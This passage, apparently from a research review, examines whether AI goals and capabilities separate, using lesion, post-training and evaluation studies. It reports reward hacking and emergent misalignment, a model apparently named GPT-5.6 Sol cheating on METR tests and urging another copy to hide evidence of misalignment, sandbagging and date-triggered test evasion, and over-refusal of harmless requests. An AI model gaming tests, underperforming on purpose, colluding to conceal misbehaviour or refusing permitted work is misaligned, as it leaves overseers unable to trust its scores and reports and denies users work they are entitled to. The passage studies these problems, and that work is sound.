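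The models' answers to harmful requests then became much less harmful, even in tests where their usual refusals no longer worked. Weights the researchers had identified using one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. The models kept most of their ability in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Their ability to follow instructions declined the most, partly because they had become more cautious and refused some harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

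Two controls make these results more convincing. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect, and neither did removing the weights ranked just below the chosen ones. The separation was clearer in safety-trained models, and in one model it grew over successive stages of training. The method doesn't find a separable part for every ability, since Orgad and colleagues could not use it to separate factual knowledge from the models' other abilities.

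Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between producing harmful answers and refusing harmful requests, since they could impair either one and leave the other intact. As with the typist's speed and accuracy, a single change could affect both measures, because a more cautious model refuses more and complies less. But caution doesn't explain why the models still answered harmful requests poorly, often with incoherent text, when they were unable to refuse. This suggests that they had lost an ability as well as become more reluctant.

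The models kept their knowledge of the subject. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain the dangers, and further training largely restored the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues point out that the weights they removed are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. A model with only those weights would not work at all. The evidence therefore suggests that harmful answers depend on a small part of the model more than other abilities do, but that this part is not a self-contained "harm module".

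Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues is more relevant to goals. They identified weights linked to emergent misalignment and removed them before training models on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. The models still learned to give the harmful advice, but they misbehaved less often elsewhere. Removing the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect, so the two problems seem to depend on different weights. A broad tendency to misbehave is closer to a goal than the ability to write a harmful answer, although a change of persona could also explain the tendency.

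### The missing lesion

A double dissociation between goals and capabilities would need one lesion that changed what a system pursues but spared its skills, and another that impaired its skills but spared what it pursues. Suppose a model that books train tickets has learned to prefer cheap ones. Researchers could measure this preference by offering it two tickets with the prices shown. To measure its skill, they could tell it exactly which ticket to book on a complicated website. The results might be:

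| | Chooses the cheaper ticket | Completes the assigned booking |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 95% | 90% |
| Lesion 1 | 52% | 88% |
| Lesion 2 | 93% | 35% |

Each damaged copy outscores the other on one measure, so a single resource can't explain these invented results. But choosing the cheaper ticket 52% of the time is close to guessing. The model may have stopped preferring cheap tickets, or it may no longer be able to compare prices. The researchers should ask it which ticket is cheaper. If it answers correctly but still chooses at random, it has probably lost the preference. Choosing the more expensive ticket almost every time would be stronger evidence of a changed preference, because general damage is unlikely to produce a consistent new one.

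The researchers should also repeat each lesion on many copies, removing a different random selection of the relevant weights each time, and try several levels of severity. The method of damage matters too. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* points out that the traditional inference assumes damage can affect one component and leave the rest intact. In an artificial network, the remaining weights keep their values but may receive inputs unlike those in training. These inputs could make a model fail at a task even if the removed weights contributed little to that task. Hanna and colleagues prefer to replace a component's activity with its activity on a different input, which keeps it within a normal range. Roll and colleagues compared setting weights to zero with setting them to their average values and got similar results.

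Researchers have some evidence for the first lesion. Mini and colleagues redirected a mouse in a maze by editing its network, and the mouse could often still find its way, although the edit may have changed a belief instead of a goal. Orgad and colleagues reduced a broad tendency to misbehave and left most of the models' abilities intact. Evidence for the second lesion is missing. Roll and colleagues and Wang and colleagues impaired language skills, but they didn't measure whether the models' preferences stayed the same. The failed attempt to remove factual knowledge suggests that broad capabilities may be hard to damage selectively. A narrow skill, such as using one website, might be a better target.

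Without the second lesion, the evidence shows only a single dissociation, and goals may just be easier to disturb than skills. Irregular words are more fragile than regular ones in Bullinaria's networks, even though the networks have no separate part for them. A model's goals could be fragile in the same way if training reinforced its skills on many more examples than its goals. A lesion that impaired a skill and spared the goal would be evidence against this explanation, though researchers would still need to test whether they could predict the effect of both lesions together. The same experiment would help a developer who needs to know whether removing a dangerous skill from a model would also make it less honest.

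## Whether post-training changes goals and leaves capabilities intact

Developers usually change a language model by training it further, rather than by damaging it. Post-training improves a model's skills as well as shaping its aims, so it is too simple to say, as people often do, that abilities come from pre-training and aims from post-training. A weaker version of the goal-capability split might still hold, in which training aimed at either values or abilities leaves the other alone. The evidence is better that training aimed at values leaves abilities alone than that the reverse is true.

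### A thin layer over old skills

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) supports the first claim. The researchers worked mostly with small networks whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they trained a network to count the letter a in strings and gave it almost no practice at counting b. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

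The network tended to learn this shortcut, which gives five instead of two when there are four a's and two b's. Simple probes could still recover the number of a's from the network's activations, and removing only 5 to 15 neurons improved its counting of a's but worsened its performance on the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small, local addition a wrapper, and conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities.

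The thickness of the wrapper depended on the training. Networks that had practiced counting b's more often in pre-training learned to count them properly, provided that some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. Fine-tuning also used small steps, a tenth or a hundredth the size of those in pre-training. In a related network, the larger steps changed the underlying computation when counting a's did not help with the new task.

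Another of their experiments is more relevant to values than counting letters is. They trained small language models to write stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. With the smaller steps, none of their three methods removed much of the information about twists from the models' activations. A model could therefore change what it wrote without losing the concept, although a probe can't show whether it would still write a good twist.

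Larger models also seem to keep their concepts during post-training. Marks and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder fitted to a pre-trained model usually works well on the post-trained version, so its features still represent similar things. But these features represent traits, such as secrecy, as well as facts and skills.

Pre-training therefore supplies possible aims too. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal that it should not reveal, and the model completed the sentence with the goal of making paperclips. Paperclips are a common example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. If they are right, post-training selects among aims that the network can already portray, much as it put a wrapper around skills already present in the networks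 Jain and colleagues studied.

### What training on preferences can cost

Keeping the same concepts doesn't guarantee the same performance. Researchers have long observed that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's outputs less diverse, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. This doesn't matter to someone who wants one polite letter, but it makes the assistant less capable for someone who wants 20 different plots for a novel, even if every plot is well written.

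Tests of knowledge would miss this kind of loss. They would also miss the one Costa and Vicente found, in which fine-tuning on harmless, secure code made models much less consistent when they answered repeatedly as the same person. It is hard to tell whether such models have lost a skill or only the tendency to use it. The ability was still there if a prompt that asks for variety restores the range of plots. If no prompt does, training has reduced what the model can do, whatever its developers meant to change.

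### When training for skill rewards cheating

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the only test is whether the program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A program that always prints 1, 2, 3 passes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is given. The model needs both the skill to find the flaw and the disposition to use it, so rewarding it for passing the test this way strengthens both.

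In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this disposition can spread. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in Anthropic's production training environments also misbehaved in ways unrelated to those tasks, as Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Training meant to teach programming had changed something more like values. The spread resembles emergent misalignment from insecure code, except that the models discovered the cheating during reinforcement learning instead of copying it from examples.

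Other experiments found much less spread. Wang and colleagues, who identified the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, also fine-tuned that model on 6,000 programming answers that cheated by changing or skipping tests or by writing in the expected results. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers on their main evaluation, but the toxic persona feature became more active on the same questions. Sabotage of oversight became more common in a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat and less common in the comparison model. A score of zero on one test of values therefore doesn't show that a model's values stayed the same.

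*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* gives stronger evidence against a general effect. It describes a model that learned to cheat in particular contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. The paper notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues' procedure also included fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Those documents might explain part of the difference, because text about an assistant can change its behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of this.

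Even the model that stayed mostly harmless had come to seek reward wherever it was easy to get. Its goals had changed, though more narrowly than if it had acquired a goal of harming people. It had also become better at finding flaws in tests, which gave it more chances to exploit them.

All these experiments involve training that rewarded or demonstrated cheating, so they don't show that rewarding honest solutions would damage a model's values. The persona selection model suggests that it might improve them. The effect seems to depend on what the rewarded behavior implies about the model's character, which is also the idea behind inoculation prompting. A developer who intends to train only a skill can still reward behavior that also teaches the model a goal.

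### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Models score much higher in mathematics and programming after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks their answers. This seems to conflict with another assumption of the common picture, that abilities come from pre-training. The models may have learned to solve new problems, or they may just be more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

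Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving models many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each, average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

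Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. On a set of hard competition problems, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model could not.

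Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked only two problems. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions raised the success rate at every number of attempts. The limit they describe therefore applies to this kind of reinforcement learning and not to post-training in general.

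Whether the base model has an ability that appears once in 256 attempts depends on the use. A program that can check its own proofs can discard 255 failed attempts and keep the one that works, but a surgeon who succeeds that rarely can't perform the operation. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the base model was already capable if a little tuning is enough to make it succeed reliably.

### Gains hidden by losses

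Chen and colleagues accept that training usually lowers a model's score when it gets many attempts at each problem, but they deny this shows that the model learned nothing new. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1/8. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is then so close to 1 that further training on that problem can barely raise it. But the training can still make the model's answers more alike, which can lower its chance of solving other problems.

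They found that most training went to problems of this kind. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, a model's accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it did better than the base model on difficult tests when both had 256 attempts per problem.

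This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from the total alone, but it is weaker as evidence of new abilities. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so the model may have been able to solve some of the "new" problems occasionally before this training. Chen and colleagues' improved training method raised the score with 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems, on a 30-problem competition. It raised scores on three other tests by at most 0.4 percentage points. The experiments used models with about seven billion parameters and a single set of training problems.

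### Choosing and combining strategies

A smaller experiment shows how methods a model has already learned can produce large improvements. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) replaced the numbers from 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols so that a model with 1.5 billion parameters couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers taught copies of the model to work forward through the steps, to work backward, or to use each approach some of the time.

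All the copies scored about 80% on problems with two to five steps. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps. The copies that knew only the forward strategy leveled off at about 60%, and those that knew only the backward strategy at about 50%, but those that knew both reached at least 95%. None of the copies developed a new strategy, but those that knew both learned to work forward on the first type of problem and backward on the second. They also made fewer mistakes when they used the right strategy, though this contributed less to their improvement.

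Improving familiar steps could still produce solutions that a model almost never found before. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof in about one attempt in a thousand. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the proof in about 35% of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities from simpler ones in roughly this way. Someone who counts an ability as new only if its steps are new would call this refinement.

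It seems that models also have to learn how to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on those skills alone might not be enough for combined tasks.

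*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports more success with a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 24 from 3, 4, 5 and 7 by writing (3 + 5) × (7 − 4). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had in training, as well as expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions like the one above before those that nest each operation inside the next, and some of the nested ones remained difficult.

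Researchers have also found some evidence of change inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 features had no detectable role in reasoning early in reinforcement learning but had one by the end. Other features were already present in the base model and became stronger. The 13 features could be new abilities, or old ones that the model had not previously used for reasoning.

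The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close the base model is to solving a task. Reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more reliable on tasks it already solves often, but it may produce new behavior on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. This fits most of the results, though they come from small models and fairly short training.

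The dispute matters for the split between goals and capabilities because choosing a strategy is not obviously a capability. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to work backward on certain problems, it changes what the model tends to do, as training on values does. Both kinds of training can work by making some of the model's available behaviors more likely than others. We call the result a gain in ability when training favors a better method and a change of values when it favors a kinder answer.

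### Keeping a goal as a skill

Some abilities are skills in handling goals. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) count four behaviors as parts of one capability: choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of the situation, holding on to higher-level goals during detailed work, and checking the result. They trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks, such as working with spreadsheets and calendars, none of which involved software engineering. The model's success rate on a test of repairing real software rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

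One of their office tasks, held back from training, was to plan a student's courses, all of which had to be at second-year level. The original model wrote down this rule and excluded a first-year statistics course. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it put the same course back and claimed that every course met the rule. The trained model kept to the rule. In a software task, the original model wrote a correct program, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test, while the trained model kept the program correct.

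Ritchie and colleagues describe the original model's failure as a lack of capability. For the course planner, that description seems better than "goal drift", because the model lost track of one requirement while working on another, and nothing suggests that it came to prefer first-year statistics.

The split between goals and capabilities can accommodate this by distinguishing a system's goal from how well the system keeps to it. A thief and a nurse both need to remember their plans, and training that improves this skill could help either. But measures of goal drift and goal-directedness then partly measure capability. Developers who make a model better at long tasks may also make it more persistent in pursuing a goal they did not intend.

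The evidence that training improved this skill is limited. After training, the model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its software repair attempts, up from 37.5%, but Ritchie and colleagues had no overall measure of how well it kept to its goals. For that they relied on selected cases in which the original model failed and the trained one succeeded. There were 77 such cases among the 731 software tasks. The net gain was about 42 tasks, so the trained model must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved, and these might have shown different changes.

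The study comes from Surge AI, which sells training data, and covers one model and one training run. Surge AI first trained the model on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that such examples can add abilities that reinforcement learning alone would not, so it is unclear which stage produced the improvement.

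### How separately the two kinds of training act

Developers can separate training on values from training on abilities to a useful degree, but not because the two change different parts of the network. Training that changes how a model behaves leaves its broad knowledge largely intact, though it may narrow the range of answers the model gives. Values are less likely to survive training for skill, because a flawed test can reward a bad goal along with a good method.

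A fairer test than any of these would start with three copies of one model. Researchers could train one on preferences, another on programming with reliable tests, and a third on the same programming problems with tests that are easy to cheat. They would then measure values, knowledge, variety and persistence in all three. If only the third copy's values changed, developers could protect values by fixing the tests. If the second copy's values changed too, developers would have to check a model's values each time they improved its skills.

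## Capability and propensity in AI evaluation

Training often changes a model's capabilities and goals together, but evaluators usually try to measure them separately. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, and a propensity evaluation measures how it tends to act when it has several options. Developers use this distinction when deciding how to release a model. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in improving AI systems, and it adapted its safeguards to each model's capabilities.

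This practice assumes that testers can measure capability and propensity separately, although in most tests they can observe only behavior, which depends on both.

### Succeeding when it tries

In everyday speech, someone who stays out of the water can still have the ability to swim. Harding and Sharadin apply a similar idea to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. In their sense, a model "tries" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They don't assume that models have a will.

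A success rate alone is not enough to show whether someone has a skill. In one example, Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He may have the skill but do badly because the room is dark. He may also do well without the skill, because he has memorized the answers for these vases or is only separating worn vases from well-preserved ones.

Testers can check whether a model is trying to answer a question by changing the question and comparing its answers. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the testers replace 23 with 24, but not when they replace the plus sign with the word "plus". If the user had told the model to always output 57, replacing 23 with 24 would not change its answer, so the original answer would not be evidence that the model can add.

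Harding and Sharadin propose that testers ask many questions under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts, and discard the outputs where the model wasn't trying. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining cases under at least one set of conditions. This helps explain why different prompts work. Showing a model a few solved examples can get it to try the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. On this account, safety training usually makes a model try less often to write hate speech, without making it worse at writing it.

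The account seems to give the wrong answer for a model that can never try. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that training had removed the ability. One fix they consider is to count only what a model could achieve through actions that are practically available to it, meaning actions it has a reasonable probability of taking. But then a large enough change in a model's propensities removes a capability by definition, so a theory designed to separate capability from propensity does not fully separate them.

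### One success rate, two explanations

Suppose a model succeeds at 30% of the tasks in a test. It may always try and succeed 30% of the time, or it may try half the time and succeed in 60% of those attempts. If it never succeeds by accident,

success rate = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries),

and a success rate of 30% fits any value of the second factor from 30% to 100%. This is a simple case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for planners and rewards, where many combinations produce the same behavior.

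The two models would respond differently to some changes. A prompt that made both of them try every time would leave the first at 30% and raise the second to 60%. But extra training that made each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed would raise both to 45%, so the testers still couldn't tell them apart.

Running each task repeatedly helps only in some cases. Suppose the second model always tries half of the tasks and never tries the others. After ten runs of each task, it will have solved about 50% of them, nearly all from the half it tries. The first model will have solved about 97%, if its chance of success is the same on every task and every run. But if the second model is equally likely to try or not on each run, it will also have solved about 97%, and the results will look the same. And when a model never solves half of the tasks, it may be unable to do them rather than not trying.

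Testers can also read the model's work and discard the cases where it didn't try, but the remaining cases may not be typical. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the model tries only the easy ones. It succeeds at 60% of those but would succeed at only 10% of the hard ones. Discarding the hard tasks gives a score of 60%, whereas the model would score 35% if it tried everything. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model tries only a narrow range of tasks.

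Trying also comes in degrees, which Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is meant to capture.

### Demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, define the difference by what makes a system's behavior change. They regard capabilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. To measure its fragility, we find out how the chance of breaking rises with the force. Testers should likewise keep the AI system the same, vary its situation, and estimate

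p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behavior v given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. A capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, and a propensity is one that varies with the incentives.

To measure a model's capability at arithmetic, for example, testers could vary the number of steps, digits, and carries. To measure its propensity to give forbidden advice, they could vary how urgently the user seems to need it, whether the user offers a moral justification, and whether anyone seems to be monitoring the conversation.

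Voudouris and colleagues argue that current tests measure neither capability nor propensity. For capability, testers usually report an average score, and for propensity, the worst behavior they managed to provoke. Voudouris and colleagues compare reporting a score of 62.5% on a mathematics test to testing the heat of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and reporting that five of the eight responded. The number would tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it would depend on the choice of indicators and wouldn't be a temperature.

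Testers also have to specify which system they are measuring. A model that can write malicious software still has that capability behind a perfect content filter, but the product that combines the model and filter does not. Similarly, a fragile glass is still fragile inside a padded box, although the glass and box together may not be.

Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "conceptually independent" dispositions. This is plausible for many features of a task. Adding digits to a sum, for example, makes it harder but gives a model no obvious reason to get it wrong on purpose. A sign that nobody is watching might make a model more willing to lie, but it doesn't make the lie harder to tell.

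A long, tedious task is harder to classify because its length can both test a model's capability and give it an incentive to cut corners. Suppose a model has to check 200 invoices and gets each one right 99% of the time. Even if it tries its hardest, it will finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time. Another model might be able to check every invoice perfectly but get the same score because it skims the later ones. This is a realistic possibility, since Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that models tend to choose the shorter version of a tedious task.

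The testers could keep the 200 invoices and raise the stakes, for example by telling the model that an auditor will recheck every line. If its score rises, the model was probably not doing its best before. If the score stays the same, the model may lack the skill, or the prospect of an audit may not affect its effort. The testers could instead present each invoice in a new conversation, but this would reduce both the tedium and the amount of text the model has to keep track of, so either could explain an improvement.

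Voudouris and colleagues allow for such cases, suggesting that other features, such as the time available and the ambiguity of the prompt, may define further kinds of disposition. Their claim of independence is therefore best read as being about two definitions, and a single feature of a task can still matter in both ways. The claim also does not imply that a system has one part that responds to demands and another that responds to incentives, because they deliberately measure dispositions without explaining what produces them.

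### Too little and too much

More skill rarely makes a system worse at a task, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. A financial adviser who is too cautious will turn down good investments, and one who is too reckless will lose the client's money. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this with a formula for the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

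P(correct) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question. The number a sets how sharply performance falls outside that range, and A adjusts the result so that the probability is 1 in the middle of the range. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues increase a when the range is narrow, which keeps the probability near 0.5 at each limit.

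Suppose the suitable range for a question runs from −2 to 2, and the adjustment raises the parameter a from 1 to about 1.65. The probability of a correct answer is then 100% for a model with a propensity of 0, about 54% at 2, and about 17% at 3.

The range depends on what is at stake. In one example, a model with a preference for red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

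If a question has no upper limit, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula turns into a standard one for capabilities, in which more is always better. Propensities and capabilities then differ in the shape of their curves, but this distinction doesn't always match the definition that Voudouris and colleagues use. They would call willingness to keep working a propensity because it responds to incentives. But for someone with 200 invoices to check, more of it is nearly always better, so its curve looks like a capability's.

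Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the formula on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. For each, they created about 250 multiple-choice questions that were easy enough for mistakes to reflect the propensity and not a lack of skill. They then used written instructions to push models toward seven levels of each propensity. In most cases, the measured levels had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed levels, though one model hardly changed when told to be more or less introverted.

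They report that capabilities and propensities together predict a model's performance on other tasks better than either does alone. One experiment used 360 questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the accompanying text, so the right response to those was to say so. They trained a program to predict which questions each model would get right, using 18 labels for the abilities each question required. Adding labels for the propensities each question called for raised the program's accuracy from about 0.68 to 0.69 on average. Accuracy here is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

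In a second experiment, which used six existing tests and 12 models, the extra labels raised accuracy by 0.019 when the program made predictions about a test it hadn't trained on. When it had trained on other questions from the same tests, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

The improvements are small, and both are over capabilities alone, so they don't show how well propensities would do by themselves. The program also used labels on the questions instead of the models' measured propensities. A label for questions that punish overconfidence might help partly because such questions are hard. The results suggest that ability labels leave something out, but are weak evidence that the missing part is a separate property of the model.

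*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides rubrics for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power, along with 8,376 questions. One language model wrote each question to suit a particular range of a propensity, and another estimated that range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges were identical for 30.5% of the questions and within one level at both ends for 83.2%, but these results are a check on the questions, not on any AI system. Each question tests for either too much or too little of a propensity, not both, so testers will need to combine questions to locate a model between two limits.

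### A model that cheats

A propensity can greatly change a capability score. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, was on software tasks, using a measure called the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

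METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also packed exploits into intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

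| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard it | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, an earlier model, while the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR's usual method gives the first figure, but METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

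A simplified example shows how the scoring rule changes the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person a day. It solves four honestly, fails at three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if the testers count cheating as failure, 57% if they discard those attempts and 70% if they count cheating as success. The model's 50% time horizon would be less than a day under the first rule and more than a day under the other two.

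The scores differ because each rule relies on a different guess about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts, which is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. For Sol, discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is one reason the interval extends to more than 11,000 hours.

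Whether an exploit should count as a success also depends on what the testers want to know. Finding one takes skill, so a tester worried about hacking might reasonably count it. A tester who wants to hire out the model as a programmer should not, because real projects don't come with a hidden answer to extract.

METR could try to get more honest attempts by changing its instructions, since it believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. The result would then depend partly on how well the new wording worked. In the end, METR judged Sol's capabilities mainly from other test scores OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

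### Models that do worse than they can

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but testers of dangerous capabilities usually worry about underestimating a model. They rely on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation by its purpose rather than by a precise distinction between skills and propensities, which it lacks. The evaluation should give an upper limit on how much harm a model will do in a particular setting, such as how many security holes it will insert into a company's code each month.

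This limit holds only if the model does no worse in the test than it would later. A model might deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks to seem safe, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also do worse because it is averse to harmful tasks, or because it imitates how a person would do the task when another method would suit it better. Human imitation is hard to classify as a matter of capability or propensity, since a model that has only learned the human method may be unable to use the better one.

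Developers can remove some of these obstacles by testing a copy of the model that they have trained to help with any request. If this training includes some dangerous tasks, it will probably expose and remove an aversion to harm. Sandbagging is harder to remove because a model could limit it to the tasks that matter most. Suppose developers have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on the task of secretly cooperating with other AI systems, and developers use that task for testing, the training will never correct it.

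Developers could train the model directly on the task they care about, but this might teach it a skill it didn't have. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model can evade safety tests by behaving badly only when the date 2024 appears. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, could probably learn to do this with direct training. Success after training therefore doesn't show that the original model could already do this. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability has the same problem, because it also relies on tuning.

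Testers can also look for suspicious patterns, such as a model that fails easy problems while solving harder ones, or one that suddenly falls below the trend set by smaller models. These checks work best for skills whose difficulty people understand. Nobody knows how good a model should be at fooling probes of its internal activations, so sandbagging on that skill could go unnoticed.

The Redwood author did not think the models of the time could sandbag selectively. That assumption is less safe now, because METR found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model needs this kind of awareness to sandbag, though the finding isn't evidence that Sol did. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore evidence that a model lacks the capability only to the extent that testers can show their elicitation worked.

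### Propensity tests that measure ability

Tests of propensity can also depend on a model's capabilities. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work in progress from early 2024, illustrates this with the difference between honesty and truthfulness. An honest model gives the answer it believes, while a truthful one gives the true answer, which usually requires knowledge as well as honesty.

Suppose a model gives its real belief 90% of the time, has true beliefs about 60% of the questions in a test, and never gives a true answer by accident. It will give true answers 54% of the time. A larger model that is equally honest but has true beliefs about 90% of the questions will score 81%. A developer who called this a test of honesty might report great progress, although the larger model is no more honest. Testers can reduce the problem by using only questions to which the model knows the answer,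 but they then need a way to find out what it knows other than asking it.

A model's harmlessness score may rise or fall as the model becomes more capable, even if its intentions stay the same. Its harmful plans may work better, which would lower the score, but it may also get better at hiding the harm, which would raise it. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* classifies truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness as strongly dependent on capability, and honesty, altruism and power-seeking as only weakly dependent on it, but acknowledges that this classification is largely speculative. In practice, power-seeking may also depend strongly on capability, since testers can miss a skillful attempt to gain power.

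Sol's bad behavior was fairly obvious, according to METR, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this behavior, because it suggests OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. But METR could become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they might have better goals or might just be better at hiding bad ones. METR believes testers can't rule out hidden bad goals with an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
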